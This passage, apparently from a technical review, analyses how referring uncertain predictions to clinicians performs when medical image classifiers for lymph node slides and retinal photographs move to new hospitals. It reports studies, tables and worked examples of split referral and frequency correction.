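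A change in the definition of disease is harder to notice. Suppose a third hospital has the same 1,000 images as the first but counts some borderline findings as disease. If this turns 40 of the 760 correct retained predictions into errors and changes no others, retained accuracy falls to 90%. Every image still gets the same score, so the average score, the referral rate and the share of positive predictions stay the same. A better score or a more sensitive alarm for unusual images would not help if it used only the images. The hospital can discover the problem only by comparing predictions with its own diagnoses.

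When data come from a different period or laboratory, a score based on the input can detect one shift and miss another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) examines such a score for flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures cells one by one as they pass through a laser. The score is the distance between a new sample's distribution of measurements and that of the training samples, and it does not use the classifier. Samples measured with a different panel of markers lay far from the training samples. Overall, one threshold withheld a substantial share of the wrong predictions and kept most of the correct ones. But for samples collected at a different time from the training set, the score was uninformative, and the threshold withheld almost no predictions.

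### Rabanser and Papernot's bound

Rabanser and Papernot ask how far a real model falls short of the ideal ordering, in which all its errors rank lowest. Their bound on this shortfall, at a given coverage, has five parts:

shortfall ≤ noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + other causes

Noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the retained cases, because some of them are ambiguous. Approximation error is meant to measure how much worse the actual model is than that classifier. Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of cases, and it shrinks as one over the square root of that number. The "other causes" are imperfect training and distribution shift.

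Ranking error is the accuracy lost by retaining the wrong cases. Let η(x) be the true probability that the model's prediction for case x is right. Then

ranking error = average η over the best selection − average η over the retained cases

where the best selection is an equally large set of cases with the highest values of η. If every prediction in the worked example were either certain to be right or certain to be wrong, ranking error would explain the whole shortfall: 5 points at the first hospital and 18.5 at the new one.

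Rabanser and Papernot start from the fact that retained accuracy equals the average η over the retained cases. They add and subtract the average η over the best selection, which splits the shortfall into the ranking error and a remainder. The remainder exists because even the best selection contains predictions that are not certain to be right. They bound it by noise plus approximation error, then use a standard inequality for averages of random samples to get the sampling term.

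Their formula for approximation error, however, does not quite match its description. It takes the difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability of disease, which is zero whenever the model predicts disease, even if "healthy" would have been the better prediction. Suppose every patient has a 40% chance of disease and the model always predicts disease. At 40% coverage, the ideal ordering is 100% accurate and the model is 40% accurate, a shortfall of 60 points. Noise accounts for 40 points, and the formulas for approximation and ranking error both give zero. Defining approximation error as the model's extra errors relative to the best classifier would account for the other 20. The bound is therefore more useful for listing the causes of the shortfall than for calculating its size.

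Recalibration achieves little when it keeps the cases in the same order. A function that always gives higher outputs for higher inputs does this, so it may make the probabilities much more accurate but leaves the ranking error unchanged. If the threshold is fixed at, say, 0.85, recalibration would change how many cases the software refers, but the developer could get the same result by moving the threshold.

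The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This cannot change the order of cases by confidence when there are two diagnoses, but it can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the first case has raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) and the second has (0, −0.1, −3). Without scaling, the first case has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. After division by 3, the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. Such swaps require an unusual combination of outputs, so they affect few cases.

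Experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, are consistent with this. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error but hardly changed the shortfall. An ensemble of five networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging several networks can change the order of the cases. Another calibration method, histogram binning, can do harm because it gives the same score to every case in a wide interval, so the software has to choose among tied cases at random.

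The theory supports the term for distribution shift less well than its other terms. The theorem covers only test cases drawn from a single distribution. Rabanser and Papernot add the shift term afterwards and state that a general measure of the difference between training and test data limits its size. They do not derive the term from the ranking of the cases, so it does not explain why confident errors become more common at a new hospital. If noise, approximation error and ranking error were measured on the new hospital's patients, they would already include the effects of the shift, and the extra term would be unnecessary. The term is needed when the others are measured on clean data, and it then has to represent every cause described above.

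### Lymph node slides from another hospital

Researchers have tested many of these ideas on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared for *WILDS*, a network classifies small patches of tissue by whether the centre contains tumour. The data include about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, with ten slides from each hospital. Half of the patches in each part of the data show tumour, so a change in the proportion of tumour patches cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

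Koh and colleagues trained networks on three of the hospitals, used a fourth to choose the training settings, and tested on the fifth, whose patches looked the most distinctive. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The odds of a correct prediction were therefore about 13.7 to 1 at the training hospitals and 2.4 to 1 at the fifth. Referral would have to multiply the fifth hospital's odds by about 5.8 just to reach the accuracy the training hospitals had without referral.

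Accuracy at the fifth hospital also depended heavily on chance. It had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Three training methods designed to cope with shifts did no better than ordinary training, averaging between 59.5% and 68.4% accuracy.

The model did worse on the fifth hospital's slides at least partly because they were unfamiliar. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They name differences in staining as the main source of variation between the hospitals. In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), researchers trained a simple model at each of the five hospitals, tested it at the other four, and divided each loss of accuracy between a change in the images and a change in the relation between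 image and diagnosis. Most of the loss came from the change in the images, which is consistent with Koh and colleagues' account. This makes Camelyon17 a comparatively favourable test for referral, since a score computed from the image could in principle detect the main change.

In *WILDS* (2020), Koh and colleagues discussed selective prediction as a possible extension but did not test it. They reasoned that a model that performs poorly after a shift might still be accurate on the cases most like its training data and could leave the rest to a pathologist. Earlier studies had found that selective prediction raised accuracy under shift. Koh and colleagues also cited evidence that referral rates are hard to control after a shift and that confidence estimates drift over time.

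Rabanser and Papernot later ran the test and found that retained accuracy was further below the accuracy of the ideal ordering on slides from the new hospital than on slides from the training hospitals. They concluded that referral no longer isolates the easy cases. They plot the result as a curve but do not give numbers. However, a larger shortfall does not by itself prove that the ranking became worse. In the worked example, the shortfall would grow from 5 points to 13.6 even if the multiplier stayed at 2.11, because the model makes more errors at the new hospital.

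*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) uses Camelyon17 to compare three confidence scores, one from an ordinary ensemble of five networks and two from credal ensembles. Credal ensembles give a range of probabilities for tumour instead of a single number, and treat a wide range as a sign of uncertainty. All three systems were trained on data from three hospitals that used one make of scanner, then tested on 255,968 patches from two hospitals with other makes.

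The range in CreDRO, the new method, runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any network in the ensemble gives. At each training step, one network learns only from the half of the examples on which it is doing worst, another learns from all of them, and the rest learn from shares in between. Wang and colleagues reason that the hard examples may resemble patients from elsewhere, so disagreement among the networks should show which predictions a shift could make unreliable. CreDE, the third system, is an earlier method from some of the same researchers. Each of its networks predicts a lower and an upper limit directly.

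CreDRO had the best accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. It also did well when the researchers corrected for starting accuracy by expressing each gain as a share of the largest possible gain. CreDE lost accuracy as it rejected more patches, so its multiplier was below 1, meaning that it referred a larger share of its correct predictions than of its errors. Wang and colleagues describe CreDE as overconfident, with low uncertainty overall and little difference between right and wrong predictions. Its accuracy fell because it ranked too many of its errors among the least uncertain patches. Low uncertainty overall would not have lowered accuracy at a given rejection rate.

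All three systems used the same type of network and the same slides, so the choice of score can determine whether referral helps or harms at a new hospital. Wang and colleagues plot the curves only for the unfamiliar scanners. A better score might raise accuracy just as much at the hospitals where the networks were trained, so the curves don't show how much of the accuracy gap CreDRO removes.

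## Eye photographs: a threshold set for 95% accuracy and applied to other clinics

Sourav and colleagues report their eye-disease classifier's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar photographs, with and without referral, so readers can calculate how much referral narrows the accuracy gap between the two. The researchers chose a confidence threshold meant to give a 5% error rate among cases that were not referred, then applied the same threshold to photographs from two outside collections. Referral narrowed the gap by about 4 percentage points on one collection and 5 on the other, but most of the gap remained.

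### Setting the threshold

The development photographs came from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh, which used two Topcon cameras. After removing the duplicates, the researchers had 4,370 images and used 3,059 for training, 655 for validation and 656 for testing. They trained three convolutional networks of different designs to predict the nine diagnoses and averaged their probabilities. The diagnosis with the highest average became the prediction, and that average was the confidence score. They then used the validation images to set a confidence threshold, aiming for 95% accuracy among retained cases.

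The first outside collection, JSIEC, is named after the Joint Shantou International Eye Centre in China. *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* (Cen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes the system for which the centre's photographs were first used. *Retinal Fundus Multi-Disease Image Dataset (RFMiD)* describes the second collection, which has 3,200 photographs from three cameras, one made by Kowa and two by Topcon.

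JSIEC and RFMiD use different lists of diagnoses from the Bangladeshi collection, so Sourav and colleagues kept only the images whose label had a direct counterpart in the Bangladeshi list. This left seven diagnoses in each collection, with 260 images from JSIEC and 1,300 from RFMiD. The networks could still choose any of the nine diagnoses, and choosing either of the two absent ones counted as an error.

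### The accuracy gap before and after referral

| Test data | Full-coverage accuracy | Coverage | Retained accuracy | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% | 1.8 |
| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% | 1.7 |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% | 1.5 |

On new photographs from the original hospitals, the accuracy of the retained predictions was within 0.3 percentage points of the 95% target. On RFMiD, a third of the retained predictions were wrong instead of the intended one in twenty, which means roughly 260 wrong diagnoses among about 770 photographs that no clinician would have read.

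Referral reduced the accuracy gap from 13.6 to 9.7 points on JSIEC and from 33.4 to 28.2 points on RFMiD, but the error rates moved further apart in relative terms. The networks made 4.7 times as many errors per photograph on RFMiD as on the internal images before referral, and 6.3 times as many after it.

The odds multipliers, calculated as in the previous section, help to explain the accuracy gaps that remained after referral. If the threshold had multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 1.79 on every dataset, as it did on the internal images, retained accuracy would have been 85.9% on JSIEC and 70.8% on RFMiD. Lower starting accuracy therefore accounts for 8.8 of the 9.7 points on JSIEC and 23.9 of the 28.2 points on RFMiD. The smaller multipliers on these datasets account for the other 0.9 and 4.3 points.

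But this calculation makes the confidence score look better than it was. The threshold referred 12% of the internal photographs, 33% of JSIEC and 41% of RFMiD. Referring more cases would normally produce a larger multiplier if the score ranked them equally well. The threshold caught about half of the errors in all three collections, but the share of correct predictions it referred rose from about 8% on the internal images to 26% on JSIEC and 32% on RFMiD. The outside clinics would at least have had a warning, since a referral rate that triples is easy to notice.

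Comparing the collections at the same coverage removes this effect. When Sourav and colleagues kept the most confident 80% of each collection, retained accuracy was 97.1% on the internal images, 83.2% on JSIEC and 61.9% on RFMiD. The multipliers were about 3.4, 1.5 and 1.2. The accuracy gap was slightly larger than with no referral, and most of it arose because confidence separated errors from correct predictions less well on JSIEC and RFMiD.

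| Accuracy gap, in percentage points | Before referral | After referral | Due to lower starting accuracy | Due to smaller multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSIEC, frozen threshold | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| JSIEC, 80% coverage | 13.6 | 13.9 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| RFMiD, frozen threshold | 33.4 | 28.2 | 23.9 | 4.3 |
| RFMiD, 80% coverage | 33.4 | 35.2 | 15.2 | 20.0 |

The AUROC of the confidence score also fell, from 0.87 on the internal images to 0.75 on JSIEC and 0.68 on RFMiD. The score therefore got worse at ranking photographs, and the frozen threshold partly made up for this by referring more of them.

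A clinic could in principle raise the threshold until accuracy was acceptable. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks could have classified at most 51.5% of the photographs in JSIEC and 14.1% in RFMiD, with the rest referred to clinicians.

Improving the classifier helped more on RFMiD. The researchers added a fourth network, trained on close-ups of the optic disc, the part of the eye where glaucoma damage is visible. All four networks have equal weight in dividing the probability among glaucoma, myopia and healthy. The addition raised full-coverage accuracy on RFMiD from 57.5% to 63.8%, and the share of photographs that could be decided with 90% accuracy from 14.1% to 30.5%. At 80% coverage the multiplier was still only about 1.2, so nearly all of the improvement in retained accuracy there came from the higher full-coverage accuracy.

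### Correcting for how common each disease is

The mix of diagnoses also differs between collections, and there is a standard way to adjust for that without any new diagnoses. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. If p(k) is how common diagnosis k was in the development data and q(k) how common it is at the new clinic, the corrected probability is

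q(k | x) = p(k | x) × q(k)/p(k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose half of the development patients had glaucoma and half were healthy, but only 10% of patients at the new clinic have glaucoma. The correction then lowers a photograph's glaucoma probability from 0.60 to 0.14. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can reorder cases substantially, because it multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by a different factor. It can therefore change which photographs the software refers at a given coverage.

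The clinic does not know q(k), so the method estimates it from the model's output. It starts with the development frequencies as its estimate, uses them to correct every prediction, and averages the corrected probabilities over all the new patients. That average becomes the next estimate, and the procedure repeats until the estimate stops changing. Alexandari and colleagues found that the method works best if the developer first recalibrates the model with a separate constant for each diagnosis.

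Sourav and colleagues applied this correction to eight systems, including each network alone and several ways of combining them. They measured the area between each system's risk–coverage curve and the curve of the ideal ordering, where a smaller area means a better ranking. On JSIEC, the area shrank for all eight systems, falling from 0.068 to 0.041 for the average of the three networks. On RFMiD, it grew for five of the eight, rising from 0.166 to 0.178 for the three-network average. When they limited the predictions to the seven shared diagnoses, the area grew for six of the eight.

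They do not explain the difference, but the method's main assumption suggests a reason. The formula is valid only if each disease looks the same in both places, and JSIEC probably came closer to meeting this condition, since accuracy fell much less there. Its mix of diagnoses probably also differed a good deal from that of the development data, which gave the formula a real change in disease frequency to correct. In the development data, a third of the photographs showed diabetic retinopathy and only 3% showed retinitis pigmentosa. The public JSIEC subset has 1,000 photographs in 39 categories, or about 26 per category, so rare diseases are likely to be overrepresented.

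The networks responded differently to healthy eyes in RFMiD. When their three-network average had to choose among only glaucoma, healthy and myopia, it classified 56% of healthy RFMiD eyes as glaucoma, although none of the 1,300 RFMiD images was labelled glaucoma. A method that uses such predictions to estimate how common each condition is will tend to overestimate glaucoma at the new clinic. It will then raise the glaucoma probability for every photograph, including those of healthy eyes, which makes the original error worse.

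Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in the images can alter a model's predictions in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. Correcting for frequency when the images have changed may badly damage both calibration and clinical performance. To tell the two apart, they estimate the new disease frequencies and resample the reference images to match. If the new images still differ from the resampled ones, something besides frequency has changed.

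A related frequency correction failed on blood-cell images. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers on white blood cells from one collection and tested them on three others, each with six different mixes of cell types. The correction lowered performance in all 18 combinations. They attribute this to the method correcting for the mix of cells but not for the effect of the scanner.

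The correction can still help when the images change. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 560 pairs of training and test data, most of which combined a change in class frequencies with some change in appearance. It usually helped when the frequencies had changed a lot. When they had changed little or not at all, it made no clear difference to some methods and slightly harmed others. So a clinic with a new camera but a similar mix of patients to the development hospital has little to gain from it.

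Even on JSIEC, a better ranking did not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. Sourav and colleagues found that the correction generally reduced the accuracy of the three-network average and concluded that it is not a dependable remedy.

### How far the figures can be trusted

All of the referral results come from one training run. The researchers repeated the training from two other random starting points but did not report referral results on the outside collections for those runs. Those results might have differed between runs, as other results did. When predictions were limited to the shared diagnoses, adding the optic-disc network raised accuracy on RFMiD by 12.5 points in the run used here but lowered it by 1.9 points in another.

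The JSIEC sample is small, and the networks retained only about 174 of its images, so their 85.0% accuracy on those images has a margin of error of about 5 points. At the frozen threshold, the JSIEC multiplier of 1.7 is indistinguishable from the internal 1.8. The difference at 80% coverage (1.5 for JSIEC, 3.4 internally) is harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers had already scored their models on both outside collections during development, and the results influenced the design of the optic-disc network. This matters less for the three-network average, which weights its members equally and so has no mixing weights to tune. The internal figures may also be too high, because the Bangladeshi collection does not identify patients and photographs of one person may be in both the training and test sets. That would exaggerate the gap between the internal and outside results.

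Some of the errors may be disagreements over labels, since the "possible glaucoma" category mentioned earlier is from JSIEC.

Counting predictions of absent diagnoses as errors greatly affects the RFMiD results. If predictions are limited to the seven shared diagnoses, full-coverage accuracy rises from 57.5% to about 68%, and the AUROC of the confidence score rises from 0.68 to 0.83. Many of the confident errors must therefore have been predictions of glaucoma or retinal detachment, the two diagnoses missing from the RFMiD sample. The stricter rule is more realistic because a clinic can't know in advance which diseases its next patients will not have, and calling a healthy eye glaucomatous is an error whether or not the test set includes glaucoma. Even under the lenient rule, the networks could classify only 52% of RFMiD photographs with 90% accuracy.

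The researchers also tested a different kind of frozen threshold, which separates positive from negative results and refers nobody to a clinician. They set it to give the system with the optic-disc network a specificity of 90% on the internal validation images, then applied it to REFUGE, a glaucoma collection they had not used in development. Specificity fell to 26.4%, so the system would have flagged almost three-quarters of the people without glaucoma. It still ranked the eyes much better than this suggests, with an AUROC of 0.885. A threshold chosen on REFUGE itself could have given 90% specificity with 70% sensitivity.

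### Missed disease after a move to another dataset

RETFound is a large network that learned general features of the retina by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled photographs. It was trained on far more eye photographs than the three smaller networks of Sourav and colleagues, who then trained it further on their own images. On RFMiD, which tested the models on a new clinic, its accuracy was 48.1%, against 57.5% for the smaller networks. Sourav and colleagues trained RETFound only once, with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

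In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) left RETFound unchanged, used it to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and trained only a small final layer to detect diabetic retinopathy of moderate severity or worse. Several versions of this layer also estimated uncertainty. The most successful was of a type meant to give higher uncertainty the more a photograph differs from the training examples, and referral at a new clinic depends on this property.

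On 366 photographs from APTOS, the collection that supplied the training data, this version missed 3 of 154 patients with the disease and raised 30 false alarms. Mardhani then ranked the photographs by entropy and referred the most uncertain 73, or 20%. The referrals included all 3 missed patients, and only 14 false alarms remained among the 293 accepted photographs. But 3 missed patients is a small number, and these were validation photographs. If Mardhani also used them to pick the most sensitive version, as the name "sensitivity-selected" suggests, the result looks somewhat better than it would on new photographs.

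Mardhani then applied the same model, without retraining, to 1,878 photographs from DDR, a larger collection. The model missed 616 of the 844 patients with the disease. Referring the most uncertain 20% of cases left 519 of those missed patients among the accepted cases, while referring 20% at random would have left about 493.

| APTOS-trained model | APTOS | DDR | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
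| Full-coverage accuracy | 91.0% | 59.9% | 31.1 points |
| Accuracy with 20% referred | 95.2% | 61.5% | 33.7 points |
| Missed patients before referral | 3 | 616 | |
| Missed patients after referral | 0 | 519 | |

Accuracy on DDR still rose slightly, because referral cut the false alarms from 137 to 59. But sensitivity among the accepted cases dropped from 27.0% to 21.6%. The model classified most of the missed patients as healthy with high confidence. Two other uncertainty measures did no better overall. One left 478 missed patients but hardly reduced the false alarms, and the other left 521.

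As a control, Mardhani lowered the decision threshold instead of referring anyone, so that a smaller probability of disease was enough for a positive result. On APTOS, the model with a threshold of 0.20 also missed no patients with the disease, but it raised 67 false alarms. Mardhani considers referral better because there are far fewer false alarms among the cases left to the model.

Referring uncertain patients and lowering the decision threshold are more similar than this comparison suggests. With two possible outcomes, entropy is highest when the probability of disease is near 0.5, so after referral the software clears only patients whose probability is well below that. A lower threshold has the same effect. If everyone with a positive result also sees a clinician, 216 of the 366 patients see one under referral (73 referred and 143 positive), compared with 221 under the lower threshold.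 The main difference is that referral marks 73 of these patients as uncertain instead of diseased.

Lowering the threshold did not make the model trained on APTOS work well on DDR. Even at a threshold of 0.01, the model missed 10 patients with the disease and flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 people without it.

A model whose final layer Mardhani trained on DDR did much better. It missed 129 patients with no referrals. Referring 20% of cases reduced this to 72, compared with about 103 with random referrals, and reduced false alarms from 307 to 194. The control could eliminate missed cases for this model too, but only with a threshold of 0.03, at which it flagged 979 of the 1,034 people without the disease. The DDR model's advantage can't be attributed to local training data alone, because it also used a different type of final layer. Mardhani transferred only one type of layer from APTOS to DDR,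 so it is unknown whether a simpler one would have failed as badly.

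## Diabetic retinopathy from the United States to India: more referral, worse results

When Mardhani moved a model to a new clinic, referring a fifth of the photographs still raised its accuracy slightly. But in an earlier experiment on the same disease, researchers trained networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. As the referral rate rose, most of the networks performed worse on the photographs that were not referred, at least by AUROC.

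Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, as part of a set of tests called the Retina Benchmark. They trained on 35,126 American photographs from EyePACS, the Kaggle dataset that Leibig and colleagues had used in 2017, and tested on 42,670 others from the same dataset. The Indian test set has 2,929 photographs from APTOS. These show a different population, were taken with different equipment, and are noisier, with blur and poor lighting.

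The networks had to detect retinopathy of moderate severity or worse, which appears in about 19% of the American test photographs and, by the counts Mardhani gives, 41% of those in APTOS. Band and colleagues compared twelve systems built on the same type of convolutional network. One was an ordinary network, and the others were Bayesian versions, which treat the network's weights as uncertain, or ensembles of three networks. The researchers ranked the photographs by entropy and referred a fixed share.

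| Ordinary network | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | Accuracy gap | AUROC, US | AUROC, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing referred | 88.6% | 86.2% | 2.4 points | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| 50% referred | 95.9% | 87.6% | 8.3 points | 0.911 | 0.801 |
| 70% referred | 96.5% | 85.4% | 11.1 points | 0.949 | 0.554 |

Without referral, the network seemed to work well in India. Its AUROC was higher there than in the United States. Almost all of the twelve systems met the British screening standard on the Indian photographs, but only the two that used Monte Carlo dropout met it on the American ones. A clinic that checked only these figures would have had no reason to expect problems.

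Referral then widened the accuracy gap from 2.4 to 11.1 points. In the study with Bangladeshi training data, lower starting accuracy explained most of the gap at the frozen threshold, but here it explains less than one point. The rest comes from the odds multiplier. At a 70% referral rate, the multiplier was 3.5 on the American photographs and 0.94 on the Indian ones, so referral lowered accuracy on the Indian photographs.

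A threshold set on American photographs and left unchanged would probably have given no warning either. A randomly chosen Indian photograph had higher entropy than a randomly chosen American one only 38% of the time, so the threshold would probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian photographs.

Referral did help mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that gives each weight a bell curve of possible values instead of a single value. Its accuracy on the Indian photographs rose from 84.1% to 92.7% when 70% were referred, and its AUROC rose slightly. But it was among the weaker systems on the American photographs, with an AUROC of 0.833 before referral, so a developer with only American data would have had little reason to choose it.

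Not every shift has this effect. In a second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with no worse than moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 98.6% when 70% of cases were referred. But every eye in that test set was diseased, so the networks could not raise the false alarms that were the problem in India.

### Why AUROC fell further than accuracy

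Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, repeated the American-to-Indian test and again found that referral made results worse, though less severely. With the same type of network, AUROC was 0.94 with nothing referred, 0.91 with half of the photographs referred, and 0.82 with 70% referred. They summarised each curve by its area, which is the average of the measure over referral rates from 0 to 95%. For AUROC, the area was 0.86, compared with 0.94 without referral.

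Accuracy suffered less, averaging 0.90 over the same referral rates compared with 0.86 without referral, although it rose and then fell as the referral rate increased. On American photographs, referral raised accuracy more, from 0.89 to an average of 0.95.

The size of the reversal depends on details of the set-up. When Band and colleagues changed one setting for smoothing the photographs before analysis, an ensemble's AUROC on the Indian photographs at a 70% referral rate rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

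AUROC and accuracy can differ because accuracy is the share of photographs classified correctly, while AUROC is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye in which the diseased eye scores higher. Suppose a system retains 300 photographs, 150 of diseased eyes and 150 of healthy ones. It classifies all the diseased eyes correctly but calls 40 of the healthy eyes diseased, with scores similar to those of the diseased eyes. Its accuracy is 260/300, or 87%. The other 110 healthy eyes score below every diseased eye, and the 40 misclassified ones score below a diseased eye about half of the time. The AUROC is therefore about (110 + 20)/150, or 0.87.

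If the retained photographs instead show 250 diseased eyes and 50 healthy ones, again with 40 false alarms, accuracy is still 260 out of 300. But only 10 healthy eyes now rank clearly below the diseased ones, so the AUROC drops to (10 + 20)/50, or 0.60. The 40 false alarms now make up 80% of the retained healthy eyes, up from 27%.

Something like this probably happened to the ordinary network in the table above, which had an accuracy of 85.4% but an AUROC of only 0.554. If a system retains almost only positive predictions, its accuracy is about the share of retained eyes that are diseased, and its AUROC can be close to chance.

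Which photographs referral should remove also depends on the measure. Referral by entropy removes those with a disease probability near 0.5, whatever the mix of patients. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, proved that removing cases from a different band of scores raises AUROC. The band starts at a score that most diseased patients exceed, and ends at a percentile of all scores equal to the AUROC times the share of healthy patients. With an AUROC of 0.94, the band would end at about the 56th percentile if 59% of the eyes were healthy, as in the Indian collection, and at about the 89th if 95% were healthy. A clinic needs correct diagnoses to find these limits, so it could not set them on the day it installed the software.

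The larger share of diseased eyes in the Indian collection does not explain the reversal. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American mix of severity grades, results after referral improved slightly but, at high referral rates, remained much worse than on the American photographs.

### Healthy eyes on the wrong side of the boundary

To find the cause, Srivastava and colleagues examined the logit, the raw output that a network gives before it computes a probability. A logit of zero means a disease probability of 0.5. Positive logits mean "diseased" and negative ones "healthy". Entropy depends only on the logit's distance from zero, so referring the most uncertain photographs removes every photograph with a logit between −L and L, and a higher referral rate means a larger L.

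Referring uncertain cases works if the errors have logits close to zero, the decision boundary, as most did for the American photographs. In the Indian collection, the logits of healthy eyes had a long tail on the diseased side. Some eyes in this tail were further from the boundary than any healthy eye the network classified correctly.

Two healthy Indian eyes might have logits of −2.4 and 3.9. The network gives the first a disease probability of 0.08 and correctly calls it healthy, but gives the second a probability of 0.98 and wrongly calls it diseased. The entropies are about 0.28 and 0.10, so as L rises, the software refers the correct prediction first and keeps the wrong one.

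By contrast, diseased eyes that the network classified as healthy mostly had high entropy and went to the clinician early, which is why accuracy rose at first. At higher referral rates, few of these errors remained, and the software began to refer healthy eyes it had classified correctly but still did not refer the confident false positives. A false positive sends a healthy person to an ophthalmologist, which is less dangerous than the confident misses that Mardhani found after moving a model from APTOS to DDR.

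Srivastava and colleagues used a simulation to show how a change of camera or population could produce such a pattern. Each simulated case has two features. One differs between classes A and B, and the other differs only between the familiar and the new source. Within each group the two features are correlated, so a classifier trained on the familiar source uses both. When the second feature changes at the new source, all the logits move in the same direction, leaving class A far from the decision boundary and class B close to it.

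With the simulation's numbers, the best boundary for the familiar source misclassifies about 0.3% of each class there. At the new source, it misclassifies about 29% of class B and almost none of class A. The feature that separates the classes has not changed, so a boundary based on that feature alone would have worked at both sources.

### Why pretraining and Bayesian uncertainty did not help

Pretraining on a wide range of images is a common way to prepare a network for unfamiliar data. Srivastava and colleagues tried a published method, REMEDIS, in which a network learns first from ordinary photographs, then from unlabelled medical images, and finally from labelled ones. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. In the second stage, they trained it on unlabelled photographs from both countries. AUROC on the Indian photographs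 was 0.95 without referral, but its average over referral rates was about 0.82, even lower than for the original network.

The middle stage uses SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each photograph. It trains the network to give the two copies similar internal representations, and to give copies of other photographs different ones. The task does not refer to disease, and the network can learn to rely on contrast, resolution and other traces of the camera because they also help to tell photographs apart.

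Measurements of the network's representations support this explanation. Given a two-number summary of a photograph's representation, a simple classifier could identify which country the photograph came from 63% of the time before the SimCLR stage and 74% of the time afterwards, so pretraining had moved the two collections further apart. The added separation explains why SimCLR did not fix the problem, but it cannot be the original cause, since networks that skipped this stage failed too. Two methods that train a network to fill in hidden parts of photographs, as RETFound's developers did, made little difference.

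Bayesian methods split the total uncertainty of a prediction into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual versions + disagreement among the versions

With Monte Carlo dropout, each repeated run counts as a version. If every version gives a healthy eye a disease probability of 0.98, disagreement is zero and the total entropy is as low as for a single network with that output. All the versions were trained on the same American photographs, so they can easily make the same mistake on Indian ones. Dropout raised the transformer's average AUROC only from 0.868 to 0.870, and combining it with SimCLR pretraining did not prevent the drop at high referral rates either.

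### Referring equal shares of positives and negatives

Two repairs did work. The simpler one, split referral, does not change the network. The software refers the same percentage of predicted positives and predicted negatives, choosing the most uncertain cases in each group. Srivastava and two of the same colleagues had introduced split referral in a workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*.

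For example, suppose a network classifies 600 eyes as healthy, each with a confidence of 0.90, and is right on 570. It classifies 400 as diseased, each with a confidence of 0.98, and is right on 320, so its overall accuracy is 89%. Referring the 500 least confident predictions removes only negatives. That leaves 100 negatives, about 95 of them correct, and all 400 positives, 320 of them correct, so accuracy falls to 83%. Split referral instead removes half of each group, 300 negatives and 200 positives. About 285 correct negatives and 160 correct positives remain, and accuracy stays at 89%.

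In this example confidence is useless within each group, so split referral only avoids harm. It raises accuracy when the more confident positives are also more often right, and likewise for the negatives. Srivastava and colleagues proved this by writing retained accuracy as

retained accuracy = k₁P₁ + k₀P₀

where k₁ and k₀ are the shares of photographs that the network classifies as diseased and as healthy, and P₁ and P₀ are the shares of retained positives and negatives that are correct. Since the software refers both groups at the same rate, k₁ and k₀ do not change. If the true chance of disease rises with the predicted probability, each group's least confident predictions are also its least accurate ones. Removing them raises P₁ and P₀, and therefore retained accuracy.

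Even badly wrong stated probabilities are acceptable as long as this order holds. The order held for the Indian photographs, but the researchers leave open what happens when a shift is severe enough to break it.

On the Indian photographs, split referral raised the transformer's average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.96 and its average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%, which is about a third fewer errors. It barely reduced performance on the American photographs. Some of the AUROC gain follows from the design, since the method always keeps some predicted negatives. The accuracy gain is better evidence that the method helps patients.

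A clinic can use split referral without any diagnoses, but it needs scores from its own patients. It would set one threshold for predicted positives and another for predicted negatives, an idea Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed in 2000 for a different purpose. Thresholds set on American photographs would not necessarily refer equal shares of the two groups in India. Split referral also does not correct confident false positives, and the most confident of these still receive a diagnosis from the software.

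### Making the two collections look alike

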